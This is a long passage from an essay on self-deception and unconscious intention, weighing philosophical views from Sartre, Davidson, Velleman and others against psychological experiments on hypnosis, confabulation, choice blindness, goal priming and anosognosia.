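In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre argued that dividing the mind does not explain how people deceive themselves. An ordinary liar knows the truth and hides it from someone else. Someone who lies to themselves must know the truth to hide it, but not know it to be fooled. Sartre thought that Freud avoided this difficulty by separating the deceiver from the deceived, which resulted in what Sartre called "a lie without a liar". In Freud's account, a drive tries to reach consciousness, a censor stops or disguises it, and the conscious ego sees only the disguise.

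He then asked which part of a patient resists treatment. Freud had reported that patients become defiant, refuse to speak or even break off the analysis when the analyst gets close to the truth. The conscious ego cannot be what resists, because it knows no more than the analyst about what the symptoms mean, and it usually sought the treatment. The repressed complex cannot be what resists either, because it is trying to reach consciousness, which is also what the analyst wants, so only the censor is left.

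But the censor has to distinguish the forbidden drives from the hunger, thirst and permitted sexual wishes that it lets through. It also has to recognise where the analyst's questions are leading. Sartre held that nobody can know something without being aware of knowing it. The censor must therefore be aware of the drive in order not to be aware of it, which is the same self-deception that the censor was supposed to explain.

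Sartre thought that all mental states are conscious, but that people do not always reflect on them. Someone absorbed in counting cigarettes is not thinking about the fact that he is counting, but if you ask what he is doing, he will immediately say "I am counting." Sartre also describes a woman whose companion takes her hand on their first evening out. Withdrawing it would spoil the evening, and deliberately leaving it there would encourage him. She talks about lofty subjects and does not notice that she has left her hand in his. On this account, her intention belongs to her as a person, as Leavy says, but it is not unconscious.

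This is plausible for the woman with her companion, who might well admit what she was doing if a friend asked her the next day. It is less plausible for the mother who could not feed her child, since nothing in Freud's report suggests that she could have told anyone she was aiming not to feed the child.

Sartre's argument against the censor depends on the claim that to know something is to be aware of knowing it. But a sleeping mother may wake when her baby whimpers and sleep through a passing lorry. Something in her tells the sounds apart without her being aware of it. Sartre could deny that this counts as knowledge, but then the censor may not need knowledge either. Freud warned an audience not to picture the censor as a stern little man in the brain.

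A simpler process might also keep a thought hidden. Kirshner notes that Freud later used anxiety to explain repression. For example, a patient might begin to think about his father's death and feel anxious. When his attention moves to something else, the anxiety subsides, and the next time his attention moves away sooner. No part of him has to know that the thought must stay hidden. Kirshner also reports Billon's proposal that people viscerally feel the states they repress and can control them only impulsively, not rationally.

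Such flinching would explain why a patient's mind goes blank. It would explain less well why a patient arrives late on the day he has promised to talk about his father, invents a dream to tell the analyst when he can no longer come late, and then starts a quarrel about fees. He would be changing his means while the outcome stayed the same, as one would expect if he had a goal. Sartre's argument is therefore strongest when the resistance is resourceful. However, Sartre took his description of resistance from Freud, and patients also have ordinary reasons to be late or to object to a bill.

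### Parts that are agents and parts that are not

In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), Davidson defended the idea of a divided mind to explain how one of a person's mental states can cause another without being a reason for it. This happens easily between two people. If I want you to come into my garden, I can grow a beautiful flower there, and you may come in to look at it. My desire caused you to come in, but it was not your reason. Davidson suggested that something similar can happen inside one person if the person's beliefs and desires form partly independent structures. The man's dread of his sister's answer might cause him to believe that he will certainly post the letter tomorrow, although dread is no reason to believe this.

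Davidson's structures resemble people in that each contains beliefs and desires that can combine to produce an action. But he did not think we had to regard them as independent agents, and he allowed them to overlap. If the man has a structure that makes him keep the letter back, it shares most of its beliefs with the rest of him, including where the postbox is and who his sister is. The structure therefore looks more like a grouping of one man's attitudes than a second owner of the intention.

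Di Francesco and Marraffa (2014), in *A plea for a more dialectical relationship between personal and subpersonal levels*, therefore treat Davidson's partition as a metaphor. The metaphor lets us describe self-deception coherently without giving up explanations in terms of reasons. It also avoids Sartre's objection, because no censor guards the boundary between the structures. But Davidson does not explain what keeps the structures apart, so he describes the man's self-deception without fully explaining it.

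David Pears came closer to giving a part its own aims. In *Motivated Irrationality* (1984), he proposed that a wish for a comforting belief can become the centre of a subsystem, which works to produce that belief in the rest of the person. A mental state belongs to the subsystem if it fails to interact with the person's other states as it rationally should. The subsystem deceives the rest of the person much as one person lies to another. It need not hide anything from itself, so Sartre's charge that the censor is in bad faith does not apply to it.

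But that reply makes it harder to call this *self*-deception. If a subsystem with its own aims is hiding the letter from the man, he is in much the same position as an employer whose secretary has hidden it. We also need to know why the subsystem would hide it. If it is protecting him from his sister's anger, it seems to care about him as a friend would, and it must understand his situation rather well. Kirshner asks what keeps the separate selves apart in similar theories, and whether those theories imply that everyone has multiple personalities.

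In *Irrationality and the Philosophy of Psychoanalysis* (1993), Sebastian Gardner objected that the parts of a mind need not be agents, and that Freud's theory does not require a second mind inside the person. A stomach is a part of a person with its own function, but it is not an agent. Similarly, the id might be a set of wishes that operate by wish-fulfilment, without any plan. On this view, Sartre refuted the claim that the mind contains a second agent, which Freud did not need to make.

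Freud seems to have wanted to avoid positing a second knower in the mind. The psychologist Simon Boag quotes Freud's suggestion that the "same consciousness turns to one or the other of these groups alternately", where the groups are sets of mental states. But Boag thinks Freud's talk of censoring and repressed agencies still requires an impossible account of the mind. Gardner's reply therefore works only if one can restate Freud's claims about the censor without treating it as something that knows and chooses.

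The case for an agent-like part seems weak in ordinary examples. For a part of the man with the letter to have an intention he does not share, it would need beliefs about how to achieve its aim and the ability to change its plans. Nothing in the example suggests that anything other than the man himself has these. The case may be stronger for people with severe dissociation, who have different memories and use different names at different times. Even then, one could say that each is a single person whose memories are available only some of the time.

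### Explaining a person and explaining a mechanism

A mechanism cannot have an intention, since an intention needs someone who intends. To decide whether a case involves only a mechanism, we need the distinction Daniel Dennett drew in 1969 between personal and subpersonal explanation. If someone asks why a woman left a party early, "She saw her former husband come in" is a personal explanation. It refers to what she saw and presumably to what she wanted, and we can ask whether she had a good reason to leave. An explanation of how she recognised him so quickly from across the room is subpersonal. It involves processes in her visual system, and it would make no sense to ask her to justify them because she has no reasons for them.

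A personal explanation and a mechanistic one can both be correct, as with the man who raises his arm to vote. Finding a mechanism behind the forgotten letter would therefore not rule out that the man who forgot it was keeping it back. Someone who says that there is *only* a mechanism has to show that no personal explanation is true. Bayne's patients with an anarchic hand are a good candidate for a case where there is only a mechanism.

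Freud's unconscious does not fall clearly on either side of this distinction. Di Francesco and Marraffa write that, from the viewpoint of orthodox cognitive science, psychoanalysis was a brilliant but failed attempt at a subpersonal psychology. Freud wanted to move away from a psychology centred on consciousness, but he kept describing unconscious processes in the terms we use for persons.

Anyone who replaces those terms with descriptions of mechanisms, and so gives up the ordinary idea of a person who thinks and wants, also needs another way to decide which processes are mental. Many neural processes support mental life without being mental, and Di Francesco and Marraffa give those in the spinal cord and the cerebellum as examples. They recommend working back and forth between explanations that refer to the person and explanations that refer to mechanisms, and revising each where necessary.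 Someone who thinks that a *mental* mechanism causes the man's forgetting would therefore have to say what makes the mechanism mental, if not something that he thinks or wants.

In *A New Language for Psychoanalysis* (1976), the American psychoanalyst Roy Schafer proposed that analysts stop talking about drives, forces and "the unconscious" and describe everything psychological as something the person does, using verbs for the actions and adverbs for how they are done. Instead of saying that a patient's hostility broke through, an analyst would say that the patient attacked someone, perhaps unconsciously or while telling himself that he was being helpful. Schafer thought that much of what patients say is "disclaimed action", as when someone says "the words just slipped out", as if the words had acted without him.

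Schafer's language avoids treating parts of the mind as little people, and it gives the patient a question he can try to answer. "What are you doing when you forget the letter?" is more useful to him than "What is your id doing?" But this language doesn't show that he is doing anything. People also take responsibility for things they didn't do, as when a child believes that she caused her parents' divorce. If an analyst tells the mother in Freud's case that she was unconsciously refusing to feed her baby, the claim may be false even though its subject is a person and its verb is active. Schafer's proposal therefore has the same weakness as Leavy's argument from the word "will".

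Di Francesco and Marraffa object to Schafer and the analysts close to him for a different reason. They think it was Freud's emphasis on biology that challenged people's confidence in their own account of themselves. They worry that a psychoanalysis concerned only with meaning might restore the conscious subject to the central place from which Freud had removed it. They seem to describe the risk fairly, although Schafer can answer that the people in his account often do not know what they are doing.

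### Velleman's friendship

In *What Happens When Someone Acts?*, Velleman (1992) gives an example that directly contradicts Leavy. He imagines a long-awaited meeting with an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him to sharper and louder replies, and the two part in anger. Later he realises that his accumulated grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship in the weeks before the meeting, and that this resolution had made his remarks so hurtful.

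Velleman accepts that his desires caused the decision, that the decision caused his behaviour, and that nothing unusual, such as a compulsion, interfered. But he thinks he can still deny that he made the decision or carried it out, because it came about in him without his taking part. He might say that it was his resentment speaking, not him.

Leavy assumes that if there was a decision to end the friendship, and nobody else made it, then Velleman made it. Velleman grants both conditions but rejects the conclusion. To defend it, Leavy would have to hold that people make any decision that arises from their own desires and guides their own behaviour, whether or not they know of it. Velleman has to explain what more was needed for him to have made the decision. He cannot just say that he was unaware of it, since Leavy accepts that and thinks he made it unconsciously.

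Velleman holds that in full-blooded action, something in the person plays the part of the agent. *Velleman's self-referential theory of action* (Speaks, 2004) explains how he tries to identify it. Harry Frankfurt had suggested that people take part in an action when they identify with the desire behind it, which he first understood as wanting that desire to move them. But people can feel alienated from this further desire too. Velleman therefore wanted a motive that people cannot step back from, because they use it whenever they step back from any other motive. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which he also describes as the desire to do what makes sense to oneself. On his account, a person takes part in an action when this desire reinforces one of their other motives.

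Speaks objects that the proposal shifts between acting for *reasons* and acting for the *best* reasons. In the friendship case, Velleman's grievances were reasons of a sort for ending the friendship, so he may have acted for reasons, but he had presumably not asked himself whether they were good enough. If taking part in an action requires only acting for reasons, it is unclear why he did not take part. If it requires a concern for the best reasons, then much thoughtless but deliberate behaviour would also happen without the agent taking part.

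*Agency and Alienation*, a reply to Velleman, rejects the search for something inside a person that plays the agent's role. It argues that the agent is the whole human being, and that if an account of action left the agent out, adding another mental state to the causes would not fix it. Someone who leaves the office, buys a newspaper and catches the bus home is fully an agent, even if she does not deliberate or express her deepest values. A person who regrets what moves her still has to admit that the motives are hers, because the desires and emotions that explain her behaviour are states of the human being who acts. The paper concludes that alienated people fall short of an ideal of self-control and self-understanding, but that this does not show that they are not acting.

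The disagreement between Leavy and Velleman is narrower than it first appears. *Agency and Alienation* quotes a footnote in which Velleman says that an agent takes part in every action at least "in the sense that he does it", so Velleman does not deny that he insulted his friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of action, from unconscious or involuntary behaviour, through purposeful activity and intentional action, to the autonomous action of self-conscious agents. Leavy could accept that ending the friendship was not autonomous, and Velleman could accept that it was more than an involuntary movement, but they would still disagree about whether Velleman *decided* to end it.

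Anscombe's point about descriptions applies here. Velleman knew that he was answering his friend sharply, and this probably made sense to him as a response to provocation. Even by his own standard, then, he was taking part under the description "answering back". He did not know that he was ending the friendship, so his desire to do what makes sense could not guide what he did under that description. This supports his claim that he did not knowingly carry out the resolution, but it does not show that the resolution belonged to anything other than him.

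It may help to ask what would have changed the conversation. Suppose that halfway through, the friend mentions that he is seriously ill. If Velleman's remarks soften, what else he knew and cared about was influencing the resolution, and we can reasonably call it his. If he keeps looking for the most wounding thing to say but uses only what serves the quarrel, his state resembles one of Pears's subsystems. If his tone stays just as sharp whatever anyone says, a mechanism such as ordinary irritability would explain it, and we should doubt that there was a resolution. Real cases will often fall between these, and people can also be stubborn about intentions they know they have.

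This test requires only that the state draw on the person's knowledge and values in a sufficiently general way; the person need not endorse it. The test also explains why the part and the person are hard to separate. The more a supposed part uses the man's knowledge of his friend, his command of language and his judgement of what will hurt, the less reason there is to attribute the intention to anyone but him.

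### Ownership and responsibility

Showing that a hidden intention is mine does not settle whether anyone may blame me for it, because a person can own an intention without being responsible for it. A small child may mean to push her brother into a pond but be unable to understand that he might drown. People can also be responsible for things nobody intended. A driver who knows he has seizures and drives anyway is to blame if one causes an accident, though he did not intend the accident and the seizure was not something he did.

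Freud discussed this question in a 1925 note on moral responsibility for the content of dreams. He thought it obvious that we must hold ourselves responsible for the evil impulses in our dreams, and asked, "What else is one to do with them?" He argued that these impulses are part of the dreamer unless spirits put them there. He answered the objection that repressed impulses belong to the id and not to the ego by arguing that the ego developed out of the id and remains joined to it. He added that what a person disowns may not only exist in them but sometimes act from within them. He left it to lawyers to construct a more limited responsibility for social purposes.

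Freud's argument resembles Leavy's, since he considers only the dreamer and alien spirits as sources of the dream and leaves out the possibility that a dream reflects no impulse to do what it depicts. But his conclusion is mainly practical. He holds that people should deal with what they find in themselves, whether or not they decided anything. This conclusion fits awkwardly with his belief that all mental life is causally determined. Carveth, in *What Does Psychoanalysis Have to Learn From Existentialism?*, argues that psychoanalysis has officially refused to acknowledge the choice and responsibility that its treatment of patients takes for granted.

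Carveth's discussion of Robert Jay Lifton's study of Nazi doctors shows the danger of transferring responsibility to a part of the person. Lifton thought the doctors avoided guilt by "doubling". They formed an "Auschwitz self" with its own standards of duty and loyalty, so the original self did not feel responsible for what they did there. Even if such a division explains how the doctors could live with themselves, it would be absurd to excuse the man who went home to his family on leave, since he had the same body and memories and went back to Auschwitz.

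Modern philosophers disagree about whether responsibility requires awareness. Angela Smith's *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005) opens with her forgetting a close friend's birthday. She neither chose to forget nor was aware of forgetting, but she felt that she owed her friend an apology, because what we remember and notice tends to reflect what we think important. On her view, people are answerable for attitudes that reflect their evaluative judgements, in the sense that we can reasonably ask them to justify those attitudes. These judgements may be tendencies to treat some things as mattering and others as not, and need not be conscious beliefs.

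In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy argues that people are responsible for an action only if they are aware of the facts that make it good or bad. They need not be thinking about those facts at the time, but the facts must be readily available to them and influence what they do. Levy argues that consciousness lets information interact with a wide range of a person's attitudes. Without that interaction, an action expresses at most some of those attitudes, not where the person as a whole stands. One of his cases is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian whom a jury acquitted after he drove to his parents-in-law's house in 1987, killed his mother-in-law and seriously injured her husband, all apparently while sleepwalking.

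If Velleman's resentment reflected a judgement that his friend had wronged him, Smith could ask him to defend or withdraw that judgement and hold him answerable for trying to end the friendship. Levy would excuse the attempt to end the friendship but not the insults, because Velleman knew he was being hurtful. The two views differ less in practice than one might expect, because people who act on hidden aims usually know they are doing something objectionable.

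Levy's view has difficulty with Smith's example of the forgotten birthday. Many people would think less of a friend who forgot their birthday every year, even though the friend was never aware of the date at the right moment. Levy can say that we are criticising the friend for not taking precautions, such as writing the date down. That works if she knew she tended to forget, but the disappointed person also seems to mind that she doesn't care enough to remember.

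Smith's view has difficulty with states that may not reflect any judgement of the person who has them. The mother who could not feed her child may have been afraid of failing, but her vomiting did not imply that she judged the baby's hunger unimportant, and it would have been cruel to ask her to justify the vomiting. Smith can accept this if the vomiting lacked the right connection with the mother's judgements. But then Smith needs evidence of what the patient judged, and in Freud's cases this is usually what the analyst and the patient disagree about.

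Much of this disagreement doesn't matter in the case of the man with the letter. He has known for three weeks that he keeps forgetting, and he could have given the letter to his wife to post. His sister can fairly complain that he didn't, whether he forgot because of an intention of his, a part of him or a habit of looking away. But if she accuses him of *deceiving* her, she needs to show that he intended to keep her from knowing.

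## Experiments on hidden goals and self-explanation in people

An experimenter can introduce an influence on someone's behavior, watch what the person does, and compare the person's explanation with the influence she introduced. Freud had no comparable way to check his patients' intentions, and neither does a sister who suspects her brother of deceiving her, because neither can observe another person's intentions directly.

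Psychologists have used such experiments to support both the claim that people misreport the causes of what they do and the claim that people pursue goals they don't know they have. Suppose a father says he shouted at his children because they were noisy, when he would not have shouted if he had slept better. He has misreported a cause, but his tiredness is not a goal, so evidence for the first claim may not support the second.

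### Post-hypnotic suggestion

In *A Note on the Unconscious in Psycho-Analysis*, Freud (1912) argued for unconscious ideas using an experiment of this kind, which he knew from the French physician Hippolyte Bernheim. A doctor hypnotises a man and orders him to do something half an hour after he wakes. The man wakes with no memory of the hypnosis and seems quite normal. At the appointed time, he feels an impulse to do it, and he does it consciously but without knowing why.

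Freud reasoned that the order must have stayed in the man's mind, since he carried it out on time. It must also have had an effect there, because it prompted the action, even though the man became conscious only of the action. The idea of the order was therefore "active and unconscious at the same time". Freud took this experiment, together with neurotic symptoms, to show that strong ideas can be unconscious, as well as those too weak to notice.

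He still used the demonstration at the end of his life. In a late essay quoted in LacanOnline's *Reading ‘The Unconscious’* (2010), he remarks that the spectators know the man's real motive because they heard the suggestion, but the man himself does not know it. He thought anyone who saw this would come away with "a conviction that can never be shaken".

But the spectators' extra knowledge is about where the man's impulse came from. He still knows what he is doing and intends to do it. He resembles the woman who checks the gas tap for the fifth time without knowing why, but still does so intentionally. As Freud describes it, the experiment shows that people can be unaware of what causes their actions. It would show a hidden goal only if the man were also trying, without knowing it, to do what the doctor had told him.

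The American psychologist John Kihlstrom explains in *Posthypnotic amnesia* that people forget a hypnotic session because the hypnotist has suggested that they will, not spontaneously. The forgetting is not repression either. What they forget survives. In *The Unconscious* (2018), Kihlstrom describes people who learned a list of animal names under hypnosis and could not remember it afterwards. They were still more likely to give the names on the list when asked to name some animals, and they could remember the list again after a prearranged signal.

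### Whether hypnotised people are playing along

A sceptic will say that these people know what the hypnotist wants and are doing it to please him. In 1954 the psychologist Fisher told 13 hypnotised people to scratch their right ear whenever they heard the word "psychology". After they had done so, a colleague came in, the conversation became informal, and the word came up in passing. Nine people who had scratched earlier did not do so this time. When Fisher hinted that the experiment was under way again, seven of the nine resumed scratching.

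Orne, Sheehan and Evans (1968), in *Occurrence of posthypnotic behavior outside the experimental setting*, thought that Fisher's subjects might reasonably have assumed that his instruction to scratch their ears ended with the experiment, since he was unlikely to want them to follow it indefinitely. They told 17 highly hypnotisable students that for the next 48 hours their right hand would rise to their forehead whenever they heard the word "experiment". They asked another 14 students, who were almost impossible to hypnotise, to fool the hypnotist into thinking they were hypnotised. The real test took place in the waiting room, where the secretary said the word while arranging payment and again when the students came back the next day.

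Five of the 17 hypnotised students responded to the secretary on both days, and none of the 14 simulators did. All but one of the simulators responded moments later when the hypnotist used the word in the corridor, so they were not simply inattentive. They evidently thought he was testing them and she wasn't. This makes it hard to explain the five students' behaviour as a performance for the hypnotist.

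The result is fragile, however, because it only just reached statistical significance, most of the hypnotised students did not respond consistently, and the secretary knew which group some of the students were in. *Behavioral persistence in carrying out a posthypnotic suggestion beyond the hypnotic context* (Damaser, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2010) reports that Spanos and his colleagues repeated the test in 1987 with student confederates who gave the cue in situations unconnected with the study. Almost nobody responded to them, although many people still responded to the hypnotist up to a week later. Spanos concluded that people carry out suggestions strategically. Yet when the experimenters asked everyone to be honest, the hypnotised people and the simulators still gave different ratings of how involuntary their responses had felt, which is difficult to explain if both groups were pretending.

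A 1960s experiment by Damaser and her colleagues shows how weak an instruction given under hypnosis can be. They gave each of 29 students 150 addressed postcards to post, one a day. Some students received the instruction under hypnosis, some as an ordinary request while awake, and some both ways. Over about ten weeks, the students who had heard the ordinary request, with or without the hypnotic suggestion, posted an average of 44 cards, while those who had received only the suggestion posted 20.5. The groups were very small, and the difference was statistically reliable only among the moderately hypnotisable students.

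In interviews, students given only the suggestion thought they should continue for as long as they felt compelled to, while those who had agreed to a request thought they should continue for as long as they could. In a similar 1998 study by Barnier and McConkey, people given a suggestion reported feeling compelled and needing little effort, while people given a request said they were doing what they had agreed to do. The suggestion seems to have changed how the students experienced the task without making them any better at it.

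People can also oblige a hypnotist while being unaware of their reasons. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* reports a consensus among rival theorists that hypnotised people's experiences really change. Theorists who explain hypnosis by expectation and motivation hold that people, without noticing, direct their attention and imagine things in ways that produce the suggested experience.

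Post-hypnotic responses do not seem to be reflexes. Kihlstrom says they take up much attention, even though people experience them as more or less automatic. When highly hypnotisable people had to respond to one digit because of a suggestion and to another because of an ordinary instruction, each task interfered with the other.

Palfi, Parris and colleagues, in *Can unconscious intentions be more effective than conscious intentions?*, tested the cold control theory of hypnosis. According to this theory, hypnotised people form an intention to respond and carry it out by ordinary means, but falsely think they don't intend to. If the theory is right, they act on the kind of intention that Anscombe's followers say is impossible.

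The test used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink. They are slow when the word is "yellow" and the ink is green, because they cannot help reading the word. Highly suggestible people do better after a suggestion that the words will look like a meaningless foreign script. The experimenters also asked the same people to deliberately imagine that the words were meaningless. Both methods reduced the interference, and the evidence favoured an equal reduction, although people felt more in control when imagining. An earlier pilot study with 33 people had given moderate evidence against the theory.

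The results were equal, as one would expect if hypnosis removes only the awareness of an intention. But different processes can produce the same result, and the experiment did not directly detect a hidden intention. Post-hypnotic suggestion is therefore good evidence that people can be wrong about why they act, but only suggestive evidence that they can be wrong about what they intend. Any hidden intention would also have come from the hypnotist.

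### Giving the wrong reason in good faith

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes that produce their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it, often with a worried look.

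In another study, students who had memorised word pairs that included "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when later asked for a brand of detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it, and almost never mentioned the words. Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders who only heard about such situations often gave the same explanations as the participants. They inferred that the participants were applying common theories about why people do things, rather than observing their own minds.

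The stocking study is less decisive than it looks. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) point out that shoppers would normally have examined the stockings from left to right. If they compared each pair with the best so far and slightly favoured the newer one, they would often choose the last pair. Position would then have influenced them only through these comparisons, so a shopper who said that the last pair felt softer might have been right about why she chose it. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report their thoughts quite accurately as they think them, and that errors arise mainly when they have to reconstruct a process afterwards.

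A false reason for a choice is harder to explain away when it refers to something the person never chose. In an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues (2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and said which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but three times with each person he used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed only about 13 percent of the switches at the time, and no more than 26 percent even when the researchers counted suspicions that came out later. Some justified their supposed choice by citing features that only the wrong photograph had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked was not wearing any.

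Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. They later found it among 180 supermarket customers, who tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then explained why they liked the other after the two were secretly switched. Some people may have noticed and been too polite to say so. But when the researchers described such a trick to people who had missed the switches, most were confident they would have noticed it.

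Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment and found that people detected about a third of the switches. When an interviewer first helped them to recall in detail how they had made the choice, they detected about 80 percent. So people may have some access to why they chose a face but not use it when simply asked for a reason. In other experiments, people who had given reasons for choosing a face they had actually rejected later came to prefer it. This suggests that a sincere explanation can create an attitude as well as misreport one. A patient who eventually avows a desire may therefore not have had it all along.

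Split-brain patients provide vivid examples. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech and the right hand, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere of a patient known as P.S. and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. He then picked a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left from a set of pictures. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

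P.S. explained without hesitation an action that his right hemisphere had started. This is a confabulation, a false explanation of one's own conduct given in good faith. But very few patients have had this operation, and P.S.'s right hemisphere understood language unusually well. The separation may also be less complete than the classic experiments suggested. Yair Pinto and his colleagues (2017) found that two patients could report objects on either side, using either hand or speech, but could not compare objects across the two sides.

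P.S. had no hidden goal in the shovel experiment, because he knew that his task was to pick matching pictures and did so with both hands. A better example of a hidden goal comes from an experiment in which researchers showed the word "walk" only to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient stood up and began to leave, and said that he was going to get a drink. Some part of him aimed to walk for a reason he did not know, but the aim came from the experimenters and lasted only for the walk across the room.

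### Goals set off by words

John Bargh and his colleagues argued in *The Automated Will* (2001) that cues in the environment can start people pursuing a goal without their knowing it. In one experiment, 78 students solved a word puzzle. Half of them had a version containing words such as "win", "succeed" and "strive", a procedure that psychologists call priming. In the puzzles that followed, the primed students found 26 words on average, compared with 21.5 for the rest.

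Seeing words about achievement might improve performance by bringing related ideas to mind, without giving anyone a goal. Bargh and his colleagues therefore looked for behaviour typical of someone pursuing a goal. When a voice over an intercom told students to stop, 57 percent of those who had seen the achievement words kept working, compared with 22 percent of the others. When the experimenters interrupted the task and then let students choose between finishing it and rating cartoons, which most people would enjoy more, 66 percent of those who had seen the achievement words went back to the task, compared with 32 percent of the others.

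In *The Unconscious Will* (2010), Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts reviewed such experiments and proposed a mechanism. A cue brings an outcome to mind, and if the person already associates that outcome with something pleasant, the pleasant feeling signals that it is worth pursuing. The person then puts effort into it without having decided to. In one example, people who were shown words about exertion too briefly to notice them squeezed a handgrip harder if those words had been paired with pleasant ones.

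These findings would support hidden goals if they were reliable, but attempts to repeat them have largely failed. Christine Harris and her colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with achievement words on 98 people and found no effect, with the averages differing slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted. They tried again with 66 people and a five-minute delay, which should have made the effect stronger, and again found no effect.

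Reviews of the published studies are more favourable to priming. Evan Weingarten and colleagues (2016) combined 352 results from 133 studies and found that priming words shifted behaviour by about 0.35 standard deviations on average, and by more when people valued the goal. A larger meta-analysis by Wenhao Dai and colleagues (2023), covering 862 results from 351 studies, found an average shift of 0.37. In both analyses, the effect remained after statistical corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

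But such corrections can only estimate what is missing from the record. Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues (2024) looked instead at 70 close replications of social priming experiments, a wider class that includes goal priming. In the 18 replications that included an author of the original study, the average effect was 0.40. In the 52 by independent teams, it was 0.002, and none found a significant effect in the expected direction. Original authors may be better at running their own experiments, but it would be surprising if that alone explained why every independent replication failed.

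The meta-analyses and independent replications of goal priming still conflict, and the replications deserve more weight because the researchers had to report whatever they found. Some kinds of goal priming may be real, particularly where people already care about the goal, but the classic experiments are now weak evidence for hidden goals in general.

They would also show less than their titles suggest. The students had agreed to do the puzzles and would presumably have said they were trying to do well, but they did not know that some words had made them try harder. In Pessiglione's related experiments, people saw a picture of a pound coin or a penny too briefly to notice it, and they squeezed harder for money when it was the pound. Billon (2011), in *Have we vindicated the motivational unconscious yet?*, remarks that these experiments show that an unconscious *cause* can influence our motivation,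 not that the motivation itself is unconscious.

### Predicting one's own implicit attitudes

Researchers often use implicit attitudes as an example of something that people cannot detect in themselves. The usual measure is the Implicit Association Test, in which people press one of two keys to sort faces or names, along with pleasant and unpleasant words. If someone is faster when one group shares a key with the pleasant words than when another group does, psychologists infer that the person has a more positive implicit attitude towards the first group. The scores often differ from the attitudes people report in questionnaires, which led many researchers to conclude that people were unaware of their implicit attitudes.

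Adam Hahn and his colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their scores before taking tests of their implicit attitudes toward five social groups. Across four studies, the predictions were surprisingly accurate. Each person's predictions for the five groups correlated with their scores at more than .5 on average, even though the scores agreed poorly with the attitudes they reported. How much the experimenters explained about the test beforehand made little difference. People also did better than they would have by guessing how others in general would score.

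When people say on a questionnaire what they think of a group, they may give the view they endorse. Someone may feel a brief unease, reject it and leave it out of the answer, yet take it into account when asked to predict their test score. This would explain why the questionnaires and the tests disagree without anyone having an inaccessible attitude. Some people may have inferred their scores from their upbringing or past behaviour, which would not show access to their own attitudes, but researchers can no longer assume that attitudes are hidden just because people do not report them. Kihlstrom notes that researchers also dispute whether the test measures attitudes at all.

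### Billon's stricter test

Billon, who holds that people feel what they repress, asks what evidence would establish the kind of "motivational unconscious" that Freud believed in. He defines a motivationally unconscious state by three conditions. The person is unconscious of it. It can serve as a motive that makes sense of what the person does, and not merely as a cause. And it is typically unconscious because the person has repressed it, which Billon regards as something people do for a motive, not something that happens to them.

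The experiments described so far do not meet this standard. The position of the stockings may have caused a choice, but it does not make the choice reasonable from the shopper's point of view. A subject who forgets a hypnotist's order has not repressed it to avoid pain, and the students in the priming experiments had nothing to repress.

Billon gives the example of Mary, who has recently been diagnosed with cancer. She sincerely insists that the doctors are mistaken, but she avoids them and changes the subject when anyone mentions illness. The philosopher Alfred Mele would say that such people have let their wishes bias their judgement without intending to deceive themselves, as a grieving son might dwell on his father's kindness until he forgets how harsh the man could be. But a person who simply believed that she was healthy would have no reason to avoid her doctors. Billon thinks an unconscious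 motive better explains this inner conflict, and why people deceive themselves about some unwelcome things and not others.

Billon then considers three kinds of research that psychologists have cited in support of Freud. In 2001 Michael Anderson and Collin Green taught people pairs of words, then showed them the first word of some pairs and told them not to think of the second. The more often people did this, the worse they later remembered the second word, even when offered money for remembering it. This shows that people can make themselves forget. But as Kihlstrom pointed out, there was no evidence that the forgotten words still influenced people or could be recovered, so the memories might have been destroyed. In post-hypnotic amnesia, the forgotten list of animals does still influence people and can be recovered, but the forgetting starts with someone else's suggestion.

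The second kind of research concerns patients with amnesia who invent events to fill gaps in their memories. One man told his neurologist about a weekend at a conference in New York, although he had been in hospital for three months. Independent raters have found that these patients distort their past in a more pleasant direction than healthy people or other amnesic patients do, which suggests that wishes influence the stories. But the patients show no sign of knowing the truth and resisting it, so ordinary wishful thinking with less control over memory would explain the results.

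The third kind comes closest. After damage to one side of the brain, usually the right, some patients are paralysed on the opposite side and deny it, a condition called anosognosia. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran had a patient who took her own paralysed left arm for her father's and explained that he had hidden beneath the table. When Ramachandran asked her to touch her nose with her left hand, she picked it up with her right hand and touched her nose with it. She behaved as if she knew that the arm was hers and that it could not move.

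More systematic studies have found the same kind of conflict. In 2010 Cocchini and colleagues tested 30 patients with damage to the right side of the brain and found eight who denied their paralysis in words but not in the way they approached tasks. In 2004 Marcel and colleagues asked patients how well they could do things that need two hands, and then how well the questioner could do them in the patient's condition. Between 15 and 50 percent of the patients with anosognosia and right-sided brain damage overrated ability more when asked about themselves than when asked about the questioner. When the researchers asked in a confiding tone whether the weak arm was ever "naughty", five patients agreed that it was, and one of them threatened to hit it.

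Some evidence also hints at a motive. Men overestimated their ability to drive more than women did, but only when the question was about themselves, which would make sense if driving mattered more to men's self-esteem. But motives do not explain every case. One patient denied her paralysis while admitting that she was blind, and it is hard to see why she would need to hide only the paralysis from herself.

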